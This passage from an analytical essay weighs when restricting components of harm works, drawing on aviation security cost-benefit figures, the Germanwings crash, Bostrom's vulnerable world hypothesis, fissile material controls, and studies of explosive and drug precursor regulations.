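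For *L* they use $50 billion, which lies between about $10 billion for an attack like the one on the Pentagon and $100 billion for one like those on the World Trade Center. They assume that each of 11 checks before boarding, from intelligence work to the checkpoint, stops 10 per cent of plots, so together the checks stop 1 − 0.9^11, or 69 per cent. They also assume that, of the plots that get through, passengers stop 5 per cent, the crew 10 per cent, any police officers aboard 1 per cent and the hardened door 75 per cent.

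Multiplying the chances of failure gives 0.31 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.25, or about 0.07, so these layers already stop about 93 per cent of plots. Stewart and Mueller then add one more measure at a time. One candidate is a secondary barrier, a light gate that closes off the area in front of the cockpit whenever the crew open the door.

| Measure added | Yearly cost | Extra plots stopped (percentage points) | Attack rate at which it breaks even |
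|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5 | One every 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 | One every 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 | 2.4 every year |

Air marshals do badly because they travel on so few flights. Outside estimates are that they cover fewer than 5 per cent, but Stewart and Mueller generously assume 10 per cent. Stewart and Mueller also round up the marshals' contribution. Using their best estimate of 0.6 points would raise the break-even rate to four attacks a year.

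Cockpit doors are far more cost-effective than air marshals. Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008) quotes an earlier paper in which Stewart and Mueller estimated that the doors reduced risk by 16.67 per cent for $40 million, while marshals reduced it by 1.67 per cent for $900 million a year. The later paper assumes the doors are already in place, but its model can also be used to estimate their value. Without the doors, the existing layers would stop 73 per cent of plots instead of 93 per cent. At $40 million a year, the doors would break even if they faced one attack every 250 years that would otherwise succeed.

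The cost-effectiveness of screening is harder to estimate because the 10 per cent figure for each check is a guess, and probably a low one. Other researchers put the checkpoint alone at 50 per cent or more. Stewart and Mueller also studied full-body scanners and concluded that there would have to be more than 1.6 to 3.3 attacks a year for anyone to be 90 per cent sure that the scanners were worth their cost.

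Some risk analysts, including Cox and Brown, reject this approach because terrorists, unlike storms and earthquakes, can study the defences against them. A probability estimated for one method of attack may therefore be out of date as soon as a new defence is in place. Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists plan badly and learn slowly. That may be true of most plotters, but the model describes the 9/11 attack, and those hijackers understood the policy of cooperation well enough to exploit it.

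The model also assumes that the layers work independently. Its authors admit this may be wrong, and it was wrong on 9/11. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 11 checks before boarding always succeed or fail together, so that combined they stop only 10 per cent of plots. The existing layers would then stop 81 per cent of plots instead of 93, and every further measure would be worth nearly three times as much. Even so, air marshals would break even only if there were more than one attack a year. The individual figures are therefore uncertain, but this kind of error is too small to close the gap in cost-effectiveness between the cockpit doors and the marshals.

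### Germanwings Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus waited until he was alone in the cockpit, then set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. He kept the door locked while others called on the interphone and knocked. All 150 people on board died, DW reports. The French air accident investigation bureau, BEA, concluded that the security requirements for the door had made it impossible to enter the cockpit before the crash.

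The regulators who wrote those requirements had assumed the threat would come from the cabin. They had planned for a pilot who fell unconscious but not fully considered one who wanted to keep everyone out. There had been a warning 16 months earlier, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner, alone in the cockpit, set the plane to descend into the ground in Namibia while someone knocked on the door. That crash killed 33 people.

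The reinforced cockpit door was only partly to blame for the Germanwings crash. Pilots had deliberately crashed airliners before such doors existed, sometimes with a colleague beside them. BEA lists a 1994 Royal Air Maroc flight on which the co-pilot was in the cockpit but could not counter the captain's actions. An open door would have given the Germanwings captain a chance to intervene, but he might still have failed to prevent the crash.

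A locked cockpit door has also protected a flight from its own captain. In March 2012, a JetBlue captain became incoherent during a flight from New York to Las Vegas and left the cockpit. When he tried to get back in, the co-pilot asked over the loudspeakers for help restraining him, and passengers held him down until the plane landed. The door and the passengers could stop him because he happened to be outside the cockpit.

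Guarding a single point of control makes it harder to seize, but also harder to take back from someone who already holds it. A strong cockpit door protects whoever is inside, so the safety of the flight depends on the earlier decision to trust them. Germanwings based that decision partly on pilots reporting their own illnesses. The co-pilot had seen several doctors and received sick notes, but he did not tell the airline that he was unfit to fly.

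BEA considered several changes, including fingerprint readers and keys that pilots could take with them. It recommended none, because each would weaken security or add cost for little benefit. FlightGlobal quotes its conclusion: "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides."

Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent precautions. This keeps a second person near the controls, but it also means letting more people into the cockpit. German pilots' and flight attendants' unions suggested abolishing the rule, and BEA, according to Euronews (2016), did not recommend making it compulsory.

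### Twenty-five years without a repeat

Nobody has repeated the 9/11 method, but it is hard to tell which measure is responsible because cockpit doors, searches, air marshals, crew instructions, intelligence work and passengers' expectations all changed within a few years of one another. GAO could not isolate the effect of even a far smaller change, allowing small scissors on board, because the TSA had changed other procedures at about the same time.

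In Stewart and Mueller's model, the benefit of the cockpit door depends on how often passengers stop hijackings. If passengers stop 5 per cent of hijackings, the door adds 20 percentage points to the share of plots stopped, but if they stop 50 per cent, it adds only about 10. Finding out which figure is nearer the truth would require observing many attempted hijackings, and there have been almost none.

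Attacks like 9/11 may also have been rare to begin with. Suppose that without any new security they would have happened once every 25 years on average, independently of one another. The chance of 25 years without an attack would then be about 37 per cent even if the new measures had no effect.

The passengers on Flight 93 fought back before any cockpit doors or lists of banned items had changed, so hijackers had lost the advantage of surprise by the end of that morning. The best-known plots against airliners over the next decade, in 2001, 2006 and 2009, all involved bombs. This suggests that would-be attackers switched to bombs because they no longer thought a hijacking would work. They could have reached that view because of the stronger doors, because passengers were likely to fight back, or both.

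## When banning an ingredient can work

Hijackers who want to crash an airliner can choose among many weapons, but they always have to reach the controls. A strong cockpit door therefore obstructs nearly every version of the 9/11 attack, including those that a ban on box cutters would miss because the hijackers use other weapons.

One can make the same comparison for any harm by listing the components that each way of causing it requires. A ban prevents the harm only if it removes at least one component from every list. In exchange, people lose the legitimate uses of whatever is banned.

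### A model with letters

Suppose there are three ways to cause some harm, which need the ingredients {a,b,c}, {a,d,e} and {b,d,f}. No single ban blocks all three. Banning a leaves {b,d,f} open, banning b leaves {a,d,e}, banning d leaves {a,b,c}, and banning c, e or f blocks only one of the three. Banning both a and f blocks them all.

Five other pairs would work too, so a regulator can choose the pair that burdens legitimate users least. Suppose the burden of a ban is 2 units for a, 10 for b, 6 for c, 9 for d, 7 for e and 1 for f. Banning a and f then imposes a burden of 3 units, and the next lowest among the pairs that work, a and d, imposes 11.

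Suppose someone then discovers a fourth route, {c,e,g}, which the ban on a and f doesn't block. If banning g costs 8 units, the lowest-cost fix is to ban c as well, which triples the total cost to 9. Banning b and e from the start would have blocked the new route before anyone knew about it, but at a cost of 17 units. The lowest-cost ban is chosen to block only the known routes, so it may fail when a new one is discovered.

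Premises 2 and 3 describe different ways a ban can fail in this model. Under premise 2, the regulator may know every set, but any ban that covers them all is too burdensome. Under premise 3, an acceptable ban covers the known sets but leaves an unknown one available. Either problem alone can make a harm impossible to prevent.

The model is stricter than real life because it counts a ban as a failure if any route to the harm stays open, however unattractive. It can identify bans that could prevent a harm altogether, but estimating how much good a ban does when it leaves a route open requires evidence from real bans.

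### Why the number of combinations proves little

A hundred common goods form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and more than 75 million sets of five. Almost all of these combinations are harmless, as are almost all of the sets of four counted earlier.

A ban should be judged by how much the dangerous sets overlap, not by the total number of possible sets. One ban can deal with a thousand dangerous sets if they all share a component, but three sets with nothing in common require three bans. Large numbers are a much bigger problem for a regulator who tries to list forbidden combinations than for one who bans a product, because banning a product doesn't require listing the sets that contain it. Removing two of the hundred goods eliminates about 7.4 million of the sets of five, including any dangerous ones among them that nobody has thought of.

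Although dangerous sets are rare, a history without accidents is weak evidence that a deliberate search wouldn't find one made of common things. Nielsen considers the example of ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. Liquid oceans don't show that ice-nine is impossible, because water molecules can arrange themselves in so many ways that billions of years of chance have tried only a tiny fraction of them. Nielsen still doesn't think ice-nine is likely.

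### Easy nukes

Bostrom's imaginary bomb made of glass, metal and a battery is a pure case of premise 2. Only one set of materials works, everyone knows what is in it, and removing any one of the three would prevent the bomb from being built.

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard was annoyed by a newspaper report in which Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". He went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if household materials had been enough.

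Szilard might first try to keep the method secret, which would mean restricting information as a component. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret, but few would listen if he didn't explain. If he convinced the American government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, universities would close their physics departments, and the physicists they dismissed would wonder what was so dangerous. Some would work it out and tell their friends. Someone might publish it in protest, laboratory staff would let details slip, and scientists abroad would discover it for themselves.

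The government could ban the materials instead, but Bostrom expects this to gain political support only after bombs have destroyed a few cities. Metal and existing glass would remain, and people would hide batteries before the authorities could seize them. Enforcement would require police raids on homes, paid informants and very harsh punishments. Even in this optimistic scenario, he thinks many cities would be lost. In his pessimistic scenario, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb any more, and the danger returns once people relearn how to make glass and electricity.

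Because Bostrom designed the example so that restriction would fail, it isn't evidence of how common such cases are. It does show that the safety of the real world after 1945 depended a lot on a fact of physics that nobody chose.

He generalises from it with the image of an urn. Inventions are balls that humanity draws out and cannot put back, and a black ball is one that destroys, by default, the civilization that draws it. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

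- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody has grounds to be confident that it is false. It is broader than the argument about ingredients because it also covers technologies that give states an incentive to strike first, and others that give millions of people an incentive to do small harms that add up. Parts that anyone can buy are relevant only to what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups.

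Bostrom illustrates the trade-off between ease and destructiveness within that type by imagining five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could instead use the year to make a pathogen that would kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. His general remedies, which include mass surveillance, are for dangers that restrictions on materials cannot prevent.

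### Fissile material

A bottleneck component is hard to make or replace, and every known way of causing a given harm requires it. Fissile material is the standard example. Strictly speaking, it is two components, because a bomb can use either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so a control that covered only one would fail.

Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, once visited the World Trade Center with the writer John McPhee and talked about how easily a small bomb could bring it down. In a passage Nielsen quotes, Taylor says that apart from plutonium and explosives, a crude bomb would need only a few things from a hardware store. Taylor found this horrifying, and may have underrated the skill involved. But no government tries to prevent nuclear terrorism by licensing hardware, because the ordinary parts don't matter as long as terrorists can't get plutonium.

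The main difficulty in building a nuclear bomb is producing the fissile material. The energy is cheap by comparison. Nielsen calculates that electricity equal to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000, whereas the project that built the first bombs cost over $20 billion in today's money. A better way of making fissile material could therefore remove much of the barrier. Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes the material easier to get. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would be worth the risk.

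The political scientist Graham Allison has based a policy on the bottleneck. He argues in *The Easiest Way We Could Stop the Prospect of Nuclear Terrorism* (2014) that "no nuclear material means no nuclear bombs". Terrorists could also steal or buy a finished weapon, but Litwak points out in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* that a state would be the source in either case. Governments can therefore concentrate on a limited number of places.

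When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 22,000 of its tactical nuclear weapons were spread across 14 new states, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine held another 3,200 strategic ones. Dick Cheney, then the US defence secretary, warned that even 99 per cent success in controlling them could leave as many as 250 unaccounted for. American money helped Russia and its neighbours to secure or eliminate the weapons. According to *Nuclear Terrorism* (Allison, 2018), nobody had found a loose one 25 years after the collapse.

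The number of states with weapons-usable material fell from 52 in 1991 to 24 in 2016. Ukraine had enough for 15 bombs in 2010 and announced in 2012 that it had removed all of it, two years before Russia invaded Crimea. Since 2004, more than 50 civilian research reactors have closed or switched from highly enriched uranium to a less enriched fuel that cannot make a bomb. Reactors that have switched lose little when a government takes highly enriched uranium away.

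Fissile material, the bottleneck in building a nuclear weapon, still needs guarding. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts the world total at about 1,810 tonnes at the start of 2025, of which 1,240 tonnes were highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes were separated plutonium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which ranks countries on nuclear security, counts 22 countries with at least a kilogram of these materials. According to NTI's *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* (2025), their scores have fallen because stocks of separated plutonium have grown, governments have become less open about their security, and violence and instability have increased. Efforts to guard against theft by insiders have stalled.

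No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb, but that is weaker evidence that the controls work than it looks. In 2004 Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years more likely than not, and bet $51 against $49 on it. He lost, then put the odds of an attack in the decade to the end of 2024 at 51 per cent or higher, and again there was none. If the chance of an attack was exactly 51 per cent in each decade, the chance of no attack in either was still about 24 per cent.

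Allison also compares annual risks of 10 per cent and 1 per cent, and the record is more informative here. The chance of 20 years without an attack is only 12 per cent at the higher risk but 82 per cent at the lower, so the record favours the lower figure by almost seven to one. It cannot show how much credit belongs to securing uranium, because the United States was also hunting down al-Qaeda's leaders, and Allison himself thinks the terrorists' main weakness was poor organisation.

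The 9/11 attacks are a poor guide to the nuclear risk because the hijackers never had to obtain anything like fissile material. A nuclear attack would also take money, recruits and secrecy, but a group's success in securing those is little evidence that it could get past the fissile material bottleneck. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Alarmism* mocks the inference that a group able to destroy two skyscrapers with box cutters and a clever plan might soon advance to nuclear weapons.

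Not every danger has a bottleneck of this kind. Nielsen thinks limits on nuclear weapons can plausibly be enforced because fissile material is scarce and capital costs are high. Nielsen contrasts this with AI, which consists mostly of ideas, although it also runs on specialised chips.

### Recipes for ruin and Hanson's doubts

Whether bottlenecks will hold for the worst harms depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) defines a "recipe for ruin" as a simple and inexpensive method that an individual or small group, with typical education and resources, could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. In the model's terms, it is a set that contains no bottleneck. Nielsen says nobody knows of one today, but expects people will probably discover some eventually if science continues under present institutions.

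He illustrates how such a thing could stay hidden with an imaginary planet where the sand is a metal that burns and the air puts out ordinary flames. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would find the idea absurd. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start a fire that burned everything in its path. Banning the metal would be hopeless because the ground would be covered in it.

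How dangerous a recipe is depends on where it is used and what has already been invented. A germ that devastates one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and a missile is less dangerous if an effective shield came first. Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" only if it would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what else people had invented. He thinks the only protection against dominant recipes might be to avoid the research that leads to them.

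People in the technology industry often say that guns, bombs, germs, planes and hacking are letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he writes that he has seen nobody produce a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years earlier.

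He also cites Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapons' theoretical lethality. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But a nuclear weapon and an AK-47 are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

Three attacks already described fit this doubt fairly well. On average, the 9/11 hijackers killed just under 160 people each, the two Oklahoma City bombers 84 each, and the driver in Nice 86. These figures differ by less than a factor of two, even though the attacks took place between 1995 and 2016 and their methods had little in common. However, three notorious cases can't establish a pattern, and dividing by the number of attackers leaves out whoever financed and trained them.

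A flat trend is some comfort about familiar weapons, but less about new discoveries. Nobody would have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of explosives up to 1944. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and considered himself an expert in explosives, said the atomic bomb would never go off. But if no run of ordinary years counts against the vulnerable world hypothesis, past data can hardly test it, and its supporters have to rest their case on physics, biology or intuition.

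Sandberg's cost comparison also leaves out theft, as a reader pointed out beneath Hanson's post. A nuclear bomb may cost as much per potential death as a rifle, but someone who steals one does not pay to develop it. Controls on weapons and fissile material exist partly to keep theft difficult.

Nielsen offers a different explanation for the flat trend. Over the past four centuries, technology has given individuals more power, while violence between people has declined and life has become safer. Individuals' effective power to do harm may never have grown much, or it may have grown while better institutions and more cooperation kept up with it. Hanson's missing data series could not show which is right, because both explanations predict few deaths. Their predictions differ only if institutions weaken or a discovery outpaces them.

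Nielsen suspects that training explains much of the disagreement. He says physicists and chemists have a sense of how much potential is hidden in matter that most economists lack, while economists understand scarcity better. That explanation fits an argument between a physicist and an economist, but it doesn't show who is right.

In his other objection, Hanson worries that extreme, unlikely scenarios will lead to bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Someone who imagines a disaster that stronger government would prevent should also imagine one that it would cause, and weighing the two is very hard. Bostrom partly accepts this, since he offers no overall verdict on stronger government and says that the strength of his reason for it depends on how probable the hypothesis is. Hanson's worry seems right for restrictions on components, since it would be a mistake to regulate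 glass because of a bomb that physics does not allow.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković thinks Bostrom relies too heavily on the picture of technologies drawn blindly from an urn. He proposes a map of possible technologies that would locate the dangerous ones in advance. To the objection that the space is too complex to map, he answers that a good car mechanic doesn't know every part in detail but knows which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail.

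Such a map would weaken premise 3, because regulators could choose bans that also covered routes nobody had used yet. But the mechanic learned from cars that had already broken down, and we have no earlier civilizations to learn from. Ćirković also lists experts who wrongly called things impossible, but concedes that their errors don't prove this problem can be solved. The map would also be dangerous, because an attacker could read it too. Bostrom warns that research into risks can add to them in this way.

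### Four conditions

Bostrom calls restricting access to materials and instruments "a great way to mitigate some kinds" of threat, but useless where too much of the economy needs them or where they are already everywhere when someone discovers the danger. Combined with the model and the nuclear case, this suggests that a component restriction should work when:

- every known route to the harm needs the component;
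- the component is hard to make, and nothing else will do instead;
- few people have a legitimate use for it, or they can switch to something safer;
- inspectors can easily detect it, or detect the work of producing it.

| Component | Every route needs it | Hard to make or replace | Few legitimate users | Easy to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material, for a nuclear bomb | Yes, if uranium and plutonium count together | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
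| Access to the cockpit, for crashing a hijacked airliner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small knives, for hijacking | No | No | Many carry them, few need them on board | Only with many false alarms |
| Glass, for Bostrom's imaginary bomb | Yes | No | No | Too common for detection to help |

As the example of glass shows, an ingredient must be scarce as well as essential for a ban to work. It is best to restrict the ingredient before it spreads, because a ban on production doesn't remove what people already own.

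When an ingredient has few legitimate users, restricting it burdens fewer people, and a detector of the same quality is more useful. Airport screeners find thousands of pocketknives a day, but each owner is almost certainly harmless, so the finds are of little use in identifying threats. A radiation detector that picks up plutonium in a shipping container has found something that almost nobody has an innocent reason to send.

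The conditions can also stop holding. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) raises the possibility that secret weapons programmes will become harder to detect as 3D printing, cheap computing and AI replace equipment and specialists that once only advanced nuclear states had. The paper models this as a contest between a state's ability to conceal a programme and other states' ability to observe it. Every bomb would still need fissile material, but these tools could help a government produce it undetected, which would weaken any restriction that relies on detection.

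Banning most candidate ingredients would work less well than banning plutonium but better than banning glass. A chemical may be essential to the easiest way of making a bomb but not to the others, or scarce in its pure form but common in a weaker form that farmers or hairdressers use. The four conditions can help identify the likely ways around such a restriction, but not how many attackers will find them.

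## What happened when ingredients were restricted

A precursor is a chemical that has ordinary uses but can also be used to make an explosive, a drug or a poison. Governments have restricted precursors for decades, and the evidence on the effects is much better for drugs than for bombs. Drug use leaves a steady record in hospitals, police laboratories and workplace tests, so researchers can often see within months whether a restriction has had any effect, while bombings are too rare to show an effect that quickly.

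### Explosive precursors in Europe

The European Union first restricted public access to explosive precursors in 2013, but let each member state decide whether to license private buyers. In 2019 it replaced those rules with *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148*, which has applied since February 2021. Sellers may not supply restricted precursors to the public, and members of the public may not possess, use or import them. According to the Luxembourg government's *Precursors to explosives*, the ban covers only products above a set concentration, so weaker versions stay on sale.

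Countries may still issue licences for a few chemicals that have a real private use, up to a second, higher limit. Lawmakers reasoned that private users hardly ever need anything stronger, because a weaker product or a different chemical can do the same job. If they are right, the restriction causes most people little inconvenience, which is one of the conditions for a workable ban. Businesses can still buy the chemicals, and sellers must report suspicious transactions.

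The amount of these ingredients on sale to the public has fallen since 2013. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the early European evidence in *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). It agreed that less was on sale and thought the authorities had become better able to investigate suspicious incidents. It also found some harm to businesses and users, and that commercial buyers were hard to tell from private ones.

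These results concern chemicals and investigations, and give little evidence of how many bombings the rules prevented. Attackers with homemade explosives killed 32 people in Brussels in 2016 and 22 in Manchester in 2017, when the 2013 rules were already in force. Those attacks show that the rules were not sufficient, but nobody knows how many others would have happened without the rules.

### Two American programmes

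In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate the sale of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser used in the Oklahoma City bomb. Nine years later the department was still working out how, and commissioned the National Academies study to help, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2017), a specialist blog. In January 2026, 30 years after the bombing, the same blog quoted the department's summary of its 2026 budget request, which still refers to a delay in implementing the programme.

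A second programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, did operate, and from 2007 it required companies with high-risk chemicals to secure their sites. A large chemical plant, like an airliner, already contains destructive power, so guarding it can prevent attackers from using the plant itself as a weapon as well as from stealing ingredients. Axios (2023) reported that the House of Representatives voted 409–1 to renew the programme in 2023, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate and the programme expired that July.

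Companies most miss the program's required check of staff and some visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which they cannot consult themselves. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) vetted about 9,000 names a month and flagged more than ten people with terrorist ties in all, according to Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress*. Four months after the lapse, Kelly Murray, CISA's head of chemical security, estimated that the missed checks would probably have identified another. At that rate, the missed checks would number about 360,000 by December 2026.

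The government has since discontinued the programme. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) reports that 89 million people lived or worked near a high-risk site in 2025, and that CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. In May 2026 CISA was still exploring whether it could use its other powers to offer vetting again.

It is hard to say how much safety the country lost. Someone who matches a watchlist is not necessarily planning an attack, so ten matches do not mean ten attacks prevented. The checks may also have deterred some people from applying for jobs. While the programme was running, GAO urged DHS to measure how much it reduced the vulnerability of chemical sites, HSToday reported.

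### Bans, licences and registries

The National Academies committee compared three ways of controlling sales to private buyers. Under a ban, only businesses can buy. A licensing system also admits private buyers whom an official has vetted. With a registry, anyone can buy after showing identification and signing for the purchase. The committee ranked the three on several benefits and costs, including these:

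| | Ban | Licence | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructing attackers' purchases | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Tracking purchases and connecting suspicious ones | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Early warning from vetting buyers | No | Yes | No |
| Cost of running the system | Lowest | Highest | Middle |
| Legitimate purchases lost | Most | Middle | Fewest |
| Extra time spent on purchases | Least | Middle | Most |

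No option was best overall. A ban obstructs the most purchases but gives investigators the least information, because people who cannot buy leave no records. Licences did at least as well as a registry on every benefit the committee ranked, but cost more to run.

The committee also suspected that the rule hardest to evade would be the most likely to push attackers toward other chemicals or other kinds of attack. If so, a strict ban might fail because attackers switch, whereas under a loose registry they might still get the chemicals they wanted.

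All these rankings come from reasoning about how each rule would work. The committee had no data to estimate bombings or deaths, and could not say how much better one option was than another. It preferred not to combine the ranks into a score because nobody had decided how to weigh an hour of a shopper's time against a small reduction in risk.

Manufacturers could avoid part of this trade-off by replacing the precursor in some consumer products with a chemical that does the same job but is no use in a bomb. The committee thought this would take research in most cases and might be impossible in others, because the property that makes a precursor useful to customers is sometimes the one that makes it explosive.

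### Switching in Northern Ireland and Afghanistan

The committee's main historical example of substitution is the Provisional IRA, the paramilitary group that fought British rule in Northern Ireland from about 1970 to the 1990s. When the authorities concentrated on individual chemicals, the IRA changed its tactics and caused as much damage as before.

The IRA's development of new methods is the best evidence in the explosives record that component restrictions are useless, but it is incomplete. The IRA might have caused more damage if it had not needed new methods. It also had experienced bomb-makers and many years to develop them, a combination few other groups have had.

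The evidence from Afghanistan is thinner. The Center for American Progress' *An Ounce of Prevention* (2015) describes homemade bombs as the weapon of choice for the Taliban and other militants there and in Iraq. The Afghan government banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 2010, but insurgents continued to get it from Pakistan, where factories produced it legally. The case shows that a national ban can do little beside an open border, but not whether bomb-makers would have managed with something else if they had lost their supply.

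Because of what happened in Northern Ireland, the National Academies committee advised governments to restrict several chemicals together. It listed 28 relevant chemicals, with ten in its highest-priority group, whereas the American programme for ammonium nitrate would have covered only one. In the model with letters, the American programme corresponds to banning one ingredient, and the committee's advice to banning enough of them to block every known set.

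Even a rule covering all 28 ingredients would leave attackers other options. Most explosives incidents in the United States involve ready-made explosive materials, and attackers can also use knives, guns or vehicles. The committee left open whether attackers who switch weapons will do more harm or less. The truck attack in Nice needed no explosive, so switching away from bombs does not always reduce the harm.

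### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

In mid-1995 American authorities closed a company that was diverting precursors to illegal methamphetamine laboratories. The economists Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used the sudden shortage as a natural experiment. They tracked prices, purity, hospital admissions and arrests in California before and after the closure, and checked whether the same changes occurred with other drugs. If hospitals had merely changed how they kept records, for example, admissions for heroin and cocaine should have changed too, but they did not.

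The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by 50 per cent and admissions for treatment by 35 per cent. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but there was no evidence of a substantial fall in property crime or violence.

The price returned to normal within four months, and purity, hospital admissions, treatment and arrests returned to near their earlier levels within 18 months. If admissions began at half their usual number and recovered steadily over the 18 months, the closure prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. That is a large benefit from closing one supplier, even though the drug trade survived.

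The closure worked because illegal laboratories had few sources for methamphetamine's main precursors. These chemicals require large-scale industrial production, as *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) points out, so the laboratories depended on a small number of legal manufacturers and whoever diverted their output. That dependence lasted only until drug producers found another supplier.

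It is harder to tell how much of the shortage the closure itself caused. A federal law tightening controls on precursors took effect the same year. One study attributed a 48 per cent fall in Californian hospital admissions to that law, almost exactly the fall Dobkin and Nicosia found, so the two studies may well have measured the same event.

### Cold medicine

Each time the federal government tightened its rules between 1988 and 2000, producers moved to a source the rules did not cover. By the early 2000s, many small laboratories were using ordinary cold medicines. WRVO (2007) reported that police seized more than 10,000 laboratories in 2003.

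Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of these medicines. They limited how much customers could buy, and most also required identification. Laboratory seizures then fell by 55 per cent in Missouri and 88 per cent in Nebraska, though some of that decline might have happened anyway. Because states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg could compare those that had already restricted sales with those that had not, while allowing for national changes and each state's own trend. They estimated that the laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36 per cent and domestic production by about 25 per cent.

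They found no change in arrests or in consumption, measured through workplace and hospital drug tests, and no increase in price. People apparently bought methamphetamine from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico were rising at the time. Closing laboratories still benefited the neighbours, since making the drug is dangerous and leaves toxic waste, but the restrictions burdened cold sufferers across the country without measurably reducing drug use.

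A later study by Freylejer and Orr, summarised in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), estimated that the restrictions raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 per cent. Imports then took a larger share of the market, which prevented 62 to 83 per cent of the price increase that would otherwise have followed. The study still found that prices rose by 30 to 55 per cent, depending on the distance from the Mexican border. The two studies differ on the price, but both conclude that imports undid much of what the laws achieved.

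Another study in the same review linked the state laws to increases of about 3 per cent in theft, burglary and assault, which may have been an unintended effect of the restrictions.

### Heroin, cocaine and fentanyl

Giommoni and colleagues collected 26 studies of 37 restrictions and judged 14 of the restrictions effective. These included both closures of companies that were diverting precursors, one in the United States and one in Mexico, and five of the ten restrictions on wholesale trade, but only seven of the 25 on retail sales. Like the cold-medicine laws, several of the effective retail restrictions reduced the number of laboratories without any sign of a smaller drug supply. The count of 14 may also be a little high, because it includes the 1995 closure and the 1995 law separately.

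Restrictions failed mainly because they covered chemicals that producers were not using, because they affected only small producers, or because suppliers found new sources. In the Czech Republic, for instance, the trade seems to have passed to organised groups who brought in precursors from neighbouring countries with weaker rules.

The effects on heroin and cocaine lasted longer than those on methamphetamine. After a 1988 American law took effect, the price of heroin rose by 93 per cent and its purity fell by 40 per cent, and the disruption lasted two to five years. After a 2006 rule on a chemical used to make cocaine, the number of Americans who had used the drug in the past year fell by 32 per cent, with little or no recovery seven or eight years later. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that methamphetamine producers can change their recipe or move their laboratories more easily than cocaine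 and heroin producers can.

That explanation fits a bottleneck, but only a handful of studies support it. Giommoni and colleagues find some of the results so remarkable that they ask for a further test. Cocaine everywhere comes from South America, so if the 2006 rule disrupted production, prices should have jumped in other countries too.

Evidence on precursor controls is weakest for fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, where it is most needed. Synthetic opioids killed 74,702 people in the United States in 2023. The United Nations placed two fentanyl precursors under international control in 2017. Producers switched to related chemicals that were not on the list, and the UN added three more in 2022. Giommoni and colleagues found no study of fentanyl precursors that met their standards, so the switch is documented, but there is no good measurement of whether the controls reduced supply in the meantime.

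Some of the newer chemicals are "designer precursors", which chemists create to avoid the rules and which often have no legitimate use. Banning one burdens almost nobody, so premise 2 of the general argument does not apply, but premise 3 still does because a regulator cannot name a chemical that nobody has made yet. A rule covering a family of related chemicals might stay effective for longer, provided the family contains few chemicals that other people need.

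### Bomb-making instructions

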